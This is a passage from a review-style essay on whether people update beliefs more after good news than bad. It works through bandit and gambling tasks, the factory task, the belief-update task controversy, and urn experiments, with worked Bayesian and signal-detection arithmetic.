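In Lefebvre and colleagues' stable pairs, optimists did not do detectably worse, whether or not they could lose money. Palminteri and colleagues also found no difference in performance between strongly and weakly biased people in their stable pairs. After the swap in the changing pair, however, more biased people chose the newly better symbol less often. The correlation between bias and correct choices was −0.66 with partial feedback and −0.47 with full feedback.

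Those correlations are large, but they concern only the 24 of each person's 192 choices that came after a swap. A person who got ten percentage points fewer of those choices right would lose about 3 points, while someone who always knew the better symbol would expect to earn about 80 points in the whole experiment. Habit may also cause part of this loss.

An optimist could lose much more by getting stuck permanently on the worse option. Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, looked for lasting false preferences by giving people two identical options and arranging the early outcomes so that one seemed better. The preference did not last when a good outcome meant winning money, but it showed signs of lasting when a good outcome meant avoiding something unpleasant. Because the options were identical, neither preference could reduce anyone's reward, but the money result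 gives no sign that a lucky start easily traps people playing for gains.

The largest loss comes from the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw 100 cards from four decks and must learn which decks are worth playing. Harada (2020), in *Learning From Success or Failure?*, gave it to 113 students at Kobe University. A card from either of the two bad decks always paid $100 but half the time also lost $250, leaving the player with a gain of $100 or a loss of $150. A card from either of the two good decks always paid $50 but half the time also lost $50, leaving a gain of $50 or nothing.

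A learner who weights good and bad news equally comes to value a card from the good decks at $25 and one from the bad decks at −$25. If the learning rate for good news is three times the rate for bad news, the learner values both at $37.50 in the long run. At any higher ratio, the learner prefers the bad decks.

Assuming fixed learning rates, Harada found that the students' rate for good surprises (α+) exceeded their rate for bad ones (α−) by 0.15 on average. In a regression, each 0.1 of this difference went with a score 134 points lower. The regression predicts about 2,602 points for a student with equal rates and about 200 points, or 8%, fewer for the average student. The difference in rates accounted for about a fifth of the variation in scores.

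It is less clear that the asymmetry caused the losses. The estimate of α− will be low for a student who returns to a bad deck after losing $250, whatever her reason for going back, so the same choices produce both the low score and the apparent optimism. Harada tried to allow for repetition by adding a constant to the value of the deck just chosen. The next prediction error partly cancels that constant, so this method separates habit from learning less cleanly than a trace that the model keeps apart from the values.

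The bias also disappeared when Harada let the learning rates change over time. In this version, a large surprise raises the learning rate for later surprises of the same sign. The average rates for good and bad news were then almost identical (p = 0.94), and students with a higher α− now scored lower rather than higher, probably because the bad decks produced the large losses that raised α−. Each version of the model fitted about half of the students best, so we can't tell from these data whether the 8% was due to optimism.

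Harada paid each of these students 3,000 yen, so the asymmetry didn't lose them any money. In the first of Lefebvre and colleagues' experiments, people believed they were playing for real money, but everyone received €80. In the second, participants received what they earned, and the optimists chose the better symbol 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the even-handed participants. These experiments compared people who already differed in their asymmetry. To measure how much money the asymmetry costs a person, researchers would have to change how much that person learns from good and bad news and see whether they then earn more.

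## People judging a fact they cannot change, with pay for accuracy

In a bandit task, an overestimate can increase a learner's reward by changing what they choose. It cannot help in this way when someone only has to judge which of two things is true, cannot affect the answer, and earns money for being right.

### The factory task

In the task used in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* (Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot, 2019), a player visits a factory and watches televisions and telephones go by on a conveyor belt. In a television factory, each item has a 60% chance of being a television and a 40% chance of being a telephone. In a telephone factory, the chances are reversed. The player watches for as long as she likes, then says which kind of factory it is. She gains points for a right answer and loses them for a wrong one.

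The game also gives her a reason to hope for one kind of factory, because she learns at the start that she has "invested" in it. Every visit to that kind brings her a bonus and every visit to the other kind a loss, whatever she answers. Both kinds are equally likely on each of her 80 visits. The researchers kept the payment sizes vague so that players could not use them to work out a strategy. They also quizzed players to check they understood that their answers did not affect the bonus.

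Suppose she has invested in televisions. A television is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely to come from a television factory as from a telephone factory, so each television multiplies the odds of the desirable factory by 1.5, and each telephone divides them by 1.5. The odds start at 1 and the bonus does not affect them, so they depend only on how many more televisions than telephones she has seen. After seven televisions and four telephones, the odds are 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.77. They would be the same after three televisions and no telephones.

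Bayes' rule does not tell her when to stop watching, which depends on how she values her time. If she always stops at the same surplus, in either direction, she gets these results:

| Surplus at which she answers | Correct answers | Items watched, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 3.8 |
| 3 | 77% | 8.1 |
| 4 | 84% | 13.4 |

### What people concluded

The 84 people in Gesiarz and colleagues' analysis judged 53.7% of the factories they visited to be desirable, significantly more than the share that were. They misjudged 31% of the undesirable factories and 25% of the desirable ones. They also watched fewer items before judging a factory desirable than before judging one undesirable. The evidence they needed shifted only slightly. The fitted curves put the point at which people were equally likely to give either answer at about 49% televisions for those who had invested in televisions and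 about 51% televisions for those who had invested in telephones. A second study with 92 people found the same pattern.

People with accurate beliefs can still give more pleasant answers than unpleasant ones, if they require less evidence before giving a pleasant one. For example, a perfect Bayesian might say "desirable" as soon as good items outnumber bad ones by two, but say "undesirable" only once bad items outnumber good ones by three. She would call 59% of factories desirable, yet she could know all along that her "desirable" answers are right 69% of the time and her "undesirable" ones 77%.

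*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that avoids this problem. Sixty people saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. One of the two tilts carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock, again whatever they answered. They identified 72% of the safe patterns correctly and 69% of the shock patterns. They also said how confident they were, under a payment rule that rewarded honest reports. Their average estimate of the probability that they had seen a shock pattern was 48.6%, when the true rate was 50% (p < 0.01). A rational judge's beliefs should average out at the true rate, as in the slot-machine example, and nobody could have stopped looking early. So in this experiment at least, the beliefs themselves had shifted, though by less than 1.5 percentage points.

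In *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions*, Globig, Witte and colleagues (2021) used the factory task to test whether the tilt depends on a person's state of mind. They told people in one group that they would have to give a filmed speech on a surprise topic in front of judges afterwards, showed them the room, and gave them hard arithmetic problems. The control group got easy problems and expected to write a short essay that nobody would judge. Reported anxiety rose by 41% in the first group and fell by 6% in the control group.

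Of the 83 people analysed, the 43 controls correctly identified 80% of the desirable factories and 72% of the undesirable ones. The 40 people under threat identified 76% and 77%, so they showed no such optimism, even though the speech had nothing to do with televisions or telephones. Unlike Gesiarz and colleagues, Globig and colleagues found no difference in how many items people watched before judging a factory desirable or undesirable, so early stopping is not a consistent part of the effect.

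### A biased start or biased accumulation

A player might lean towards the desirable answer before she sees anything, or she might give the good items too much weight as they appear. Either would make her choose the desirable answer more often. Researchers distinguish the two with the drift-diffusion model, which uses both what people decide and how long they take.

The model is a noisy, continuous version of counting the surplus. A running total starts between two boundaries, one for each answer. It drifts towards one of them at an average speed set by the evidence, with random jitter, and the player answers when it reaches a boundary. Fitting the model means finding the starting point, the drift rate, the distance between the boundaries and the time spent on everything else (such as pressing the key) that best reproduce people's answers and response times.

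A head start has a fixed size, so it matters most for quick answers, made before much evidence has come in, whereas a bias in the drift adds up for as long as the player keeps watching. Two players who give the same share of pleasant answers can therefore have different patterns of fast and slow answers.

Gesiarz and colleagues found that a model with biases in both the starting point and the drift fitted best. The starting point was 51.2% of the way to the desirable boundary, so the path to the desirable answer was about 5% shorter than the path to the other. The drift was also faster in desirable factories. The drift bias was positive in 87% of individual estimates and the starting-point bias in 62%, but the fitting method pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, so these shares probably overstate how uniform people were.

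The evidence for the drift bias is more consistent than the evidence for the head start. In Globig and colleagues' control group, the starting point was 48%, slightly pessimistic but not clearly different from the middle, while the drift was 0.63 in desirable factories and 0.46 in undesirable ones. Under threat, the two drift rates were 0.55 and 0.63, a difference that could be due to chance. A newer paper, *The cognitive mechanisms behind wishful predictions* (Strueder, Park and colleagues, 2026), reports both kinds of bias. In its experiment, 147 people saw grids of squares in two colours and predicted the colour of a square drawn at random. When they wanted one colour to come up, they needed less evidence to predict it and read the evidence more favourably.

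We can convert the drift bias into something like the asymmetry ratio. If there is no head start, the log-odds of a correct answer are proportional to the drift rate. For the controls, the log-odds were 1.39 in desirable factories (80% correct) and 0.94 in undesirable ones (72%), so the drift was about 1.47 times as fast in desirable factories. Suppose a player gives each good item a weight of k and each bad item a weight of 1. The average item then moves her belief towards the right answer by 0.6k − 0.4 in a desirable factory and by 0.6 − 0.4k in an undesirable one. The ratio of these two amounts is 1.47 when k is about 1.08. Gesiarz and colleagues' error rates give a k of 1.07.

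So an 8% difference in weight is enough to produce the whole effect, because most of the good and bad items cancel each other out. The extra weight applies to every good item, including the ones that cancel.

The ratios estimated from bandit tasks are much larger, 1.6 and 2.5 in the experiments by Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues. In this task, a player with k above 1.5 drifts towards the pleasant answer in both kinds of factory and becomes surer of it the longer she watches. With k = 3, for example, ten typical items from an undesirable factory (four good and six bad) would count as 12 points for the desirable factory and 6 against it. The two-rate learning rule fails at the same point, since its long-run estimate of a 40% share exceeds one half once k passes 1.5. A weight in a running count is not quite the same as a learning rate, but people plainly do not show such a large asymmetry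 in this task.

Gesiarz and colleagues warn that a bias in accumulation could grow as more evidence comes in. With k at 1.08, the bias grows only up to a point. Under the model, if the controls had waited for twice as much net evidence, they would have identified about 94% of desirable factories and 87% of undesirable ones. With three times as much, the figures would be 98% and 94%.

The model cannot explain why the drift is biased. Adding 1.04 for each good item and subtracting 0.96 for each bad one gives the same total as adding or subtracting 1 and then adding 0.04 after every item. The first method would suggest that people notice or remember good items better. The second looks more like a growing urge to give the pleasant answer, even though people see the evidence correctly.

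### What the bias cost

Globig and colleagues found no difference in overall accuracy between the two groups (p = 0.90). The controls averaged 76.0% across the two kinds of factory, and the threatened group averaged 76.5%. With about 40 people in each group, though, the comparison could easily miss a drop in accuracy of a percentage point or two.

Signal detection theory gives a sharper estimate because it separates how well a person can tell two things apart from which answer she favours. Suppose the strength of the evidence varies from visit to visit, following one bell curve for desirable factories and another, equally wide, for undesirable ones. The player says "desirable" whenever the evidence is above a cut-off. To judge 80% of desirable factories and 72% of undesirable ones correctly, she must place the cut-off 0.842 standard deviations below the centre of the desirable curve and 0.583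 above the centre of the undesirable one. The centres are therefore 1.425 standard deviations apart. An unbiased player who could tell the factories apart equally well would put her cut-off halfway between the centres, 0.712 from each, and would judge 76.2% of each kind correctly.

The controls' 76.0% is only 0.2 points lower, or about one extra mistake in 550 visits. The same calculation for the other groups gives equally small losses:

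| Group | Correct when the truth was welcome | Correct when it was unwelcome | Average | Unbiased judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gesiarz and colleagues | 75.2% | 69.0% | 72.1% | 72.2% |
| Globig and colleagues, controls | 80% | 72% | 76.0% | 76.2% |
| Globig and colleagues, under threat | 76% | 77% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Engelmann and colleagues, four experiments | 78.1% | 69.8% | 74.0% | 74.1% |

The loss is small because a slight bias changes only the answers that were nearly a toss-up. Moving the cut-off slightly from the middle adds mistakes about undesirable factories but removes almost as many about desirable ones. The loss grows roughly with the square of the shift. A player with the controls' sensitivity who was right about 88% of desirable factories and 60% of undesirable ones would average 74%. Her cut-off would be 3.6 times as far from the middle as the controls' cut-off, and she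 would lose 2.2 percentage points of accuracy, about twelve times as much as they did.

A bias in when to stop may neither reduce accuracy nor require more items. The lopsided Bayesian who stops at a surplus of two good items or three bad ones is right 72.5% of the time and watches 5.6 items on average. An even-handed player who stops at a surplus of two on 59% of visits, and at three on the rest, has exactly the same accuracy and watches the same number of items on average.

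These estimates understate the harm to individuals, because a strong optimist and a strong pessimist cancel out in the group average even though both make mistakes. Engelmann and colleagues found stable differences between people in three later experiments, where participants risked losing money instead of getting a shock. A person's bias in one half of the trials correlated at around 0.5 with their bias in the other half, and some people leaned pessimistic.

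In one of these experiments, with 221 people, the gap between welcome and unwelcome patterns was especially large, at 17 points. Based on group averages alone, this gap would reduce accuracy by about half a point. But people were 2.7 points more accurate on trials where they had nothing to lose than on the other trials. Individual differences may account for some of this difference in accuracy, and the threat of a loss may also have distracted people. In the experiment where people judged whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, the corresponding difference in accuracy was close to zero.

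Engelmann and colleagues put the monetary cost in the 17-point experiment at £0.87, about ten minutes' pay on the website where they recruited. They multiplied an £8 prize by the 10.9-point drop in accuracy on the loss patterns. This figure is right for someone facing bad news, but it leaves out the patterns on which the same bias made people more accurate. They conclude that the prospect of losses did not reduce accuracy when averaged over all the patterns. A person who is unsure what she saw still cannot gain by leaning towards the pleasant answer, because she cannot know when doing so will help.

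### When the two mistakes are not equally bad

All of this assumes that the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful. In an example from Globig and colleagues, someone in a dark alley hears a pop that could be a gunshot or a champagne cork. A person who mistakes a gunshot for a cork and walks towards it could die, while running from a cork wastes only a minute.

Suppose that a player loses 5 points for judging an undesirable factory desirable and 1 point for the opposite mistake. Over 100 visits, half to each kind of factory, the controls would make 14 mistakes of the first kind and 10 of the second, and lose 80 points. The unbiased player would lose 71. The bias had added almost nothing to losses before, but here it adds 12%, because each mistake it adds loses five times as many points as each one it removes.

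But the unbiased player does badly too. With these penalties, the best policy is to say "desirable" only when the odds are better than 5 to 1, which requires four more good items than bad. By the signal detection estimate, a player with the controls' sensitivity who set her cut-off at those odds would lose only 41 points. If missing a good factory carried the larger penalty instead, the controls' optimism would help, and they would lose 64 points while the unbiased player would lose 71.

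Globig and colleagues suggest that losing one's optimism under threat may be adaptive, because a false "all is well" is likely to do the most harm in dangerous surroundings. This is reasonable, but their experiment does not test it, since the threatened group faced the same payments as the controls and gained no measurable advantage from its caution.

When one mistake would do more harm than the other, that also justifies only acting more cautiously, not changing what one believes. Someone who hears a pop can think it was probably a cork, at odds of 3 to 1, and run anyway. She would gain nothing by persuading herself that it was a gunshot, unless she could not make herself run without believing it.

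*Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) proposes a model in which people's conscious beliefs depend on value as well as probability. An unconscious process first calculates the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule. It then weighs the value of accepting each one, both if it is true and if it is false, and the hypothesis with the higher expected value becomes the conscious belief. Under this model, experiencing more harm from one kind of error than another could shape a belief directly.

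### Why wanting matters when choosing does not

In bandit tasks, the confirmation pattern disappeared when the experimenters made the choice, which suggests that people favour evidence that they chose well. Participants do not choose the factory, yet they still show a bias. These findings may be compatible, because a difference in weight of 7% or 8% would be very hard to detect in the learning rates fitted to a bandit task. People could have a weak general preference for good news and a much stronger preference for evidence that they chose well.

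People might also feel that their answers affect the outcome. In three of their experiments, Engelmann and colleagues asked participants what had determined the losses. The 81% who answered correctly had a bias of 8.3 points, compared with 9.7 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37), so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause of the bias.

Hedging does not explain the bias either. A player who wanted insurance would say "undesirable" more often, so that she would at least collect the prize for being right if the factory was the bad one. Her answers would then look less optimistic than her beliefs.

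Attention is harder to rule out. Players are told that they have invested in televisions, and that alone might make televisions stand out on the belt. Globig and colleagues' result counts against a simple version of this idea, because the threatened group had investments too and showed no bias. But anxiety can also draw attention towards bad signs, which might offset the effect of the investment in that group.

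Engelmann and colleagues favour the explanation that a pleasant belief is itself a relief. In their model, a person who sees a pattern forms an honest estimate and then shifts it to make the wait for a possible shock less unpleasant. The best shift is

σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here σ is how much she minds the anticipation, q is the chance of a shock if the pattern is the bad one, Z is how bad the shock would be, and M is the prize for accuracy. The last term, λ, is how hard she finds it to deceive herself, and it is lower when the evidence is vague. Rigoli's model can give a similar result. If a right answer is worth 1 and believing in the desirable factory is worth an extra 0.1, the player will believe in that factory at any probability above 0.45.

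The experiments support only part of this. People were more biased when the patterns were harder to make out, as the formula predicts. But they were not significantly more biased when they stood to lose £5 instead of £0.10, and a larger prize for accuracy did not make them less biased. In the 17-point experiment, the bias was 16.6 points with a prize of £0.10 and 17.0 points with a prize of £8. People took longer and reported more concentration when the prize was larger, but they could not see a pattern any better after it had gone from the screen.

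A larger prize did reduce bias for some people when effort could improve the evidence. In the dot task, people could take up to 40 seconds and count the dots if they wanted to. Those who sometimes counted were less biased when the prize was high. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant bias. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that people do not weigh the comfort of a belief against the money it could lose them. People seem to shift their beliefs as far as the evidence allows, and pay for accuracy seems to reduce bias only by leading them to gather better evidence.

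The relief explanation also has to account for a difference between gains and losses. In a fifth experiment, 300 people started with £16 and lost £0.50 whenever a bad pattern appeared, while another 300 started with nothing and gained £0.50 whenever a good one did. Both groups could earn the same amounts. The first group was too optimistic by about 14 points. The second was too pessimistic by about 5 points, though some of that may have been hedging. The factory task combines a bonus with a loss, so it cannot show whether players were hoping for the bonus or dreading the loss.

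The threat of a speech removed the bias, which is odd if dread produces it. One possible reason is that players could relieve their fear of a shock by believing that a pattern was safe, but they expected the speech whichever factory they were in. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of threat in the same task.

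## People revising beliefs about their own future and ability

A person's own risk of cancer or burglary matters to them long after an experiment ends, unlike the televisions in the factory task. Psychologists mostly study beliefs about such risks with the belief-update task. Sharot, Korn and Dolan introduced it in 2011 and reported that people revise their estimates more after good news than after bad. Since 2016, researchers have argued about whether this result shows optimism or a flaw in the task.

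### The belief-update task

A participant reads a description of an unpleasant event, such as card fraud, and estimates how likely it is to happen to her. She then sees the average risk for people like her, and later she estimates her own risk again. If her first estimate is 40%, an average of 30% is good news and an average of 50% is bad news. In either case, the researchers record how many percentage points her second estimate moves toward the average. In the original version, people do this for 80 events.

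Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, studied how 27 people revised estimates of their own risk. Participants first guessed the average person's risk, then their own. The researchers invented the "true" averages so that good and bad surprises would be about equally large, and kept earlier answers on the screen so that no one had to remember them. People lowered their estimates by 7.5 points after good news and raised them by 6.5 after bad news (p = 0.02). Good surprises averaged 13.5 points and bad ones 13.9, so people moved by 56% of a good surprise and 47% of a bad one, an asymmetry ratio of 1.2.

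### How a Bayesian can look optimistic

Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argued that the method behind such results is unsound. One problem is that the average risk is not the participant's own risk. A woman with good locks can reasonably put her risk of burglary below the average, and when she learns the true average, she should keep that difference. By Bayes' rule,

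new own odds = (old own odds / guessed average odds) × true average odds

Suppose she considers four events that all have a true average of 30%, and she believes that her odds are half the average person's in each case. She guesses the average too low twice and too high twice, by the same amounts:

| Her guess of the average | Her own risk, before | Her own risk, after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
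| 10% | 5.3% | 17.6% | +12.4 |
| 20% | 11.1% | 17.6% | +6.5 |
| 40% | 25.0% | 17.6% | −7.4 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 17.6% | −15.7 |

The original method classifies news as good or bad by comparing the true average with her first estimate of her own risk. In the third row, she had put her own risk at 25%, so an average of 30% counts as bad news. But she had expected an average of 40%, so the news was good, and she was right to lower her estimate. The method records this change as a move of 7.4 points in the wrong direction. Although she made no mistake, her average update under this method is 15.7 points after good news and 3.9 after bad.

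If the researchers instead compare the true average with her guess of the average, the gap shrinks to 11.5 points against 9.5. Some gap remains because she thinks she is safer than most people, so her own risk rises slowly with the average when the average is low and faster when it is high. Guessing the average 20 points too high therefore raises her own estimate more than guessing it 20 points too low reduces it. A woman who thought she was less safe than most would show the opposite gap.

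Rare events cause a further problem because estimates can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the true average is 30%, a person can guess too high by up to 70 points but too low by only 30. Guesses spread evenly over the scale will miss by 35 points on average when they are too high and by 15 when they are too low. Someone who always moves halfway to the truth will lower her high estimates by an average of 17.5 points and raise her low ones by 7.5.

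The same arithmetic makes a rational person look pessimistic about pleasant events, because a lower chance of one is bad news. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, people's updates looked optimistic for unpleasant events and pessimistic for pleasant ones, whereas someone who simply favours good news should look optimistic about both.

### The defence

In *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, Garrett and Sharot (2017) accepted that the original method can misclassify a trial as good or bad news. They gave the example of a person who puts her own risk of robbery at 10% and the average at 40%, then learns that the average is 30%. But they cited two earlier studies that asked people for both estimates and still found the bias, because the method misclassified few trials. In one of them, *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias* (Garrett and Sharot, 2014), people also seemed to update optimistically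 about the average person's risk. Their prior beliefs could explain that asymmetry, but not the asymmetry in how they updated beliefs about themselves.

Garrett and Sharot answered the finding on pleasant events by simulating people with no bias. Each simulated person made a random first estimate, then moved it a random part of the way towards the true average. With the lists Shah and colleagues had used, in which most events were rare, all 1,000 simulated experiments showed a significant bias, optimistic for unpleasant events and pessimistic for pleasant ones. With averages spread around the middle of the scale, only 5% did, as expected by chance.

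This reply is a large concession, because it confirms that a list of mostly rare events can create the pattern by itself. But it also means the pessimism about pleasant events may have been false too, in which case it isn't evidence against a real bias. Garrett and Sharot therefore built a balanced list. They asked 227 people which of 100 everyday events had happened to them in the past month, then had other people estimate their own chances of experiencing 54 of these events in the month ahead. This second group updated optimistically about both the pleasant and unpleasant events.

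Their argument about how safe people think they are is weaker. A Bayesian shows no bias if she rates her own odds the same as the average person's, which is a ratio of 1. Shah and colleagues simulated people with an average ratio of 0.70, whereas Garrett and Sharot found an average of 1.12 in real participants, which did not differ significantly from 1. But averaging ratios can mislead. Someone who rates her odds at half the average for one event and double the average for another has an average ratio of 1.25, although the two differences cancel out. In Kuzmanovic and Rigoux's data, the average ratio was about 1.55, yet people thought themselves safer than average on 56% of trials.

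It is better to calculate the Bayesian answer for every trial and compare it with what the person did. Garrett and Sharot did this for 32 people, who departed further from Bayes' rule after bad news than after good (p < 0.05). Kuzmanovic and Rigoux found the same, and their figures show how large the departures were:

| | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate of own risk | 41.8% | 37.9% |
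| Second estimate by Bayes' rule | 30.7% | 49.8% |
| Actual second estimate | 34.2% | 44.3% |
| Actual change as a share of the Bayesian change | 68% | 54% |

People revised their estimates too little after both good and bad news. Their estimates were still 3.5 points too pessimistic after good news and 5.5 points too optimistic after bad news. Over all trials, they ended up about one point more optimistic than a Bayesian with the same starting beliefs, so underreacting to news in general distorted individual estimates far more than favoring good news did.

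Even this comparison assumes that people believed the averages they saw. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux invented these averages, which came to 34% on good-news trials and 59% on bad-news trials. A participant who knew that few misfortunes are as common as 59% had reason to distrust the bad-news figures more, and a Bayesian updates less on figures she distrusts. The researchers excluded one participant who noticed the manipulation.

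### Events that nobody hopes for or fears

If people update more on good news because they want it to be true, the asymmetry should disappear for events they don't care about. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, tested this with neutral events in three preregistered experiments with 300 people. Participants still appeared to update in a biased way, changing their estimates more when an event turned out to be less likely than they had expected. The results varied between samples and methods of analysis in ways the researchers could not interpret.

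Garrett and Sharot (2023) disputed this in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*. The true averages in Burton and colleagues' lists centred on about 30% on a scale from 0 to 100, a skew that makes downward changes look larger. Burton and colleagues had also left a fourth experiment, with 200 people, out of their combined results. When Garrett and Sharot added it, three of the four supplementary analyses no longer showed a significant effect. But the p-values for those three were 0.06, 0.06 and 0.07, which is weak evidence that there was no effect.

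Garrett and Sharot then ran their own experiment with 100 people and 39 events, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. The averages for these events ranged from 10% to 70%, and people could enter estimates from 3% to 77%, so they had equal room for error in both directions. The main analysis found no difference between upward and downward changes in people's estimates (p = 0.74).

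Three other analyses of the same data found significant differences, two of them in the opposite direction to Burton and colleagues' result. In one, people made 67% of the change Bayes' rule prescribes when revising upward and 46% when revising downward. For unpleasant events, a distortion like this would make people look pessimistic, so it cannot explain the optimism in earlier studies. But it does show that a comparison with Bayes' rule can yield an asymmetry even when people have no preferred outcome, which supports Burton and colleagues' criticism of the methods.

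A small optimistic bias in beliefs about one's own risks is probably real. It appears in studies that ask people what they think the average is, and in the one study that used a balanced list of pleasant and unpleasant events. But the gap in Kuzmanovic and Rigoux's experiment was only one point, and the choice of events or scale alone can produce a larger gap. A study that controls for neither is therefore weak evidence of optimism.

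### Under threat and in a pandemic

The optimistic tilt in the factory task disappeared when people expected to give a filmed speech. *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat* (Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues, 2018) used the same threat with the belief-update task. Nineteen people expected the speech, and 16 served as controls. The controls responded more strongly to good news than to bad (p = 0.004), while the threatened group showed no significant difference. The threatened group responded more to bad news than the controls did (p = 0.02) and about equally to good news. People whose anxiety and skin conductance (a sign of arousal) had risen more also responded more to bad news. Garrett and colleagues found a similar link with anxiety in 28 Colorado firefighters who did the task while on duty.

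Garrett and colleagues measured how people responded by correlating the size of each person's updates with the size of the surprises. Someone who always updates by a tenth of the surprise has a perfect correlation, and so does someone who always updates by nine tenths. The threatened people may have scaled their updates to bad news more consistently without making larger ones, so this result cannot be converted into an asymmetry ratio.

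*Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* (2025) compares 65 people in France who did the task during the pandemic with 58 who did it before the outbreak or after the state of emergency had ended. The tendency to update more after good news than after bad disappeared during the pandemic and returned afterwards. In a model with separate learning rates for good and bad news, people still learned more from good news during the pandemic, but by a smaller margin. A group of 28 people who did the task both before and during the first lockdown showed the same change, so differences between the groups probably don't fully explain the result.

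In both studies, people responded more evenly to good and bad news, but for different reasons. In the laboratory, threatened people took more notice of bad news. In the pandemic, people learned less from good news, and their learning rate for bad news was no higher than usual. When they overestimated their risks, they also did so by more than other people, so they had more to correct but corrected less of it.

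Neither change seems to be a rational response to evidence. Expecting to give a speech is not evidence about burglary, so by Bayes' rule it should not affect how much a person learns from burglary statistics. Garrett and colleagues suggest that extra caution under threat is adaptive, as do Globig and colleagues. It could be if one danger is often a sign of others, but neither experiment tests this.

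People in the pandemic had a better reason for how they revised their beliefs, because statistics from before 2020 might have understated the risks they now faced. Someone who suspected this should have discounted good news but not bad, which is roughly what people did. However, participants expressed more confidence in the averages during the pandemic than outside it, which counts against this explanation.

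A change of mood fits both results more easily, since an anxious person may attend to warnings and a gloomy one may not believe good news. The direct evidence for this is thin. In *The effect of induced optimism on the optimistic update bias*, researchers tried to train people to be more optimistic. The trained participants with mildly low mood showed a high update bias, but the training changed neither their general optimism nor their mood. A better test would use a threat that is relevant to only half of the events. If people adjust rationally, their learning should change only for those events. The speech was unrelated to any of the events and still had an effect, which suggests a general change in people's state.

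Garrett and colleagues say that ignoring bad news likely leads people to prepare poorly for natural disasters, but they did not measure this. Participants in the belief-update task only report estimates, so overoptimistic participants do not skip precautions or lose money during the task.

### Experiments with a known Bayesian answer

In the belief-update task, researchers have to infer the Bayesian answer from what people say about themselves and the average person. Economists avoid this by giving people clues of known reliability, like the items on the factory's conveyor belt.

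Studies conflict on whether people respond more to good news or to bad. Eil and Rao found in 2011 that people responded more to good news than to bad about their looks, but not about their intelligence. Möbius and colleagues also found a stronger response to good news when people revised beliefs about themselves, while Coutts found a stronger response to bad news. In *Belief updating*, Barron (2020) counts three economic studies in which people responded more to good news, three in which they responded more to bad news, and four that found no difference.

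Barron added a study in which only money was at stake. A computer chose one of two urns, one with five blue balls and three red, the other with three blue and five red. Each of the 222 participants knew the chance that it had chosen the mostly blue urn, which ranged from 1/6 to 5/6. They then saw five balls, drawn one at a time and put back, and reported their belief after each. By Bayes' rule, a blue ball multiplies the odds of the blue urn by 5/3 and a red ball divides them by 5/3. In two of the three groups, the blue urn paid a £10 bonus and the red urn only £0.10, so a blue ball was good news. In the third group, both urns paid £0.10.

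People could hedge against missing the £10 by reporting a lower chance of the blue urn than they believed. Barron therefore had people report chances that they already knew, under the same payments, and used the errors to correct their other reports. The estimates below show how much weight people gave to each ball, where 1 is the Bayesian weight:

| Group | Weight on blue balls | Weight on red balls |
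|---|---|---|
| Both urns worth the same | 1.09 | 1.16 |
| Blue urn worth £10, payments shown as one sum | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Blue urn worth £10, payments shown separately | 1.14 | 1.11 |

The two weights did not differ significantly in any group. Barron also compared people who had the same starting odds and saw equally informative balls, a test that doesn't assume any model of how people learn. None of the 45 comparisons was significant, although chance alone would produce about two. Nor did the average result from a large group of optimists and an equally large group of pessimists cancelling each other out.

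This rules out a large asymmetry but not a slight one. The p-values imply a standard error of roughly 0.09 for the difference between the two weights in each £10 group. An 8% difference, which would account for the results in the factory task, could therefore easily go unnoticed, but the much larger ratios estimated from bandit tasks could not.

Slightly optimistic reports would also have cost Barron's participants very little money. Under the payment rule, a report 5 percentage points away from a person's true belief reduces her expected payment by half a penny, and a report 20 points away reduces it by 8 pence. Participants still stayed close to Bayes' rule on average.

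### Why the results conflict

One reason may be that in experiments on ability, the kind of news people receive depends on the kind of people they are. Barron points out that when a clue depends on a personal trait, people with different traits receive different clues. Suppose half of the participants are able and follow Bayes' rule, while the other half are less able and always revise their beliefs half as far as they should. If clues about ability are right 75% of the time, able people receive three quarters of the good news and a quarter of the bad. The average weight on good news is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875, and on bad news it is 0.625. The researchers would find a ratio of 1.4, although nobody treats good and bad news differently. If the less able people revised further instead, the same experiment would seem to show pessimism.

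Starting beliefs could have a similar effect. Someone who gives more weight to evidence that supports what she already believes will look optimistic if she thinks well of herself, and pessimistic if she does not. This fits the finding that Möbius and colleagues' participants learned more from good news, while Coutts's participants, whose starting expectations were lower by design, learned more from bad news. But it cannot explain all the optimistic results, because neither Eil and Rao nor Möbius and colleagues found that people favoured evidence for their existing beliefs.

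The order of the clues can also make people look optimistic or pessimistic. In *Belief Bias Identification*, Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026) had 88 people estimate the share of red balls in 30 urns. For 15 of the urns, they also received a cent for every red ball inside, so a red ball was good news. People who overreact to three balls of the same colour in a row can look optimistic or pessimistic if the model leaves out such runs. Adding other biases to the model one at a time removed about 29% of the optimistic classifications and about 26% of the pessimistic ones, and adding runs removed the most. Money at stake had no significant effect across all participants, and among individuals, pessimism distorted beliefs more than optimism did.

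So the urn experiments provide no evidence that people generally become optimistic when a good outcome would earn them money. The ego experiments do not support the idea that the asymmetry requires a threat to the ego, either. For many people, intelligence matters at least as much to their self-image as looks do, yet Eil and Rao found the asymmetry only for looks, and Coutts found the reverse asymmetry.

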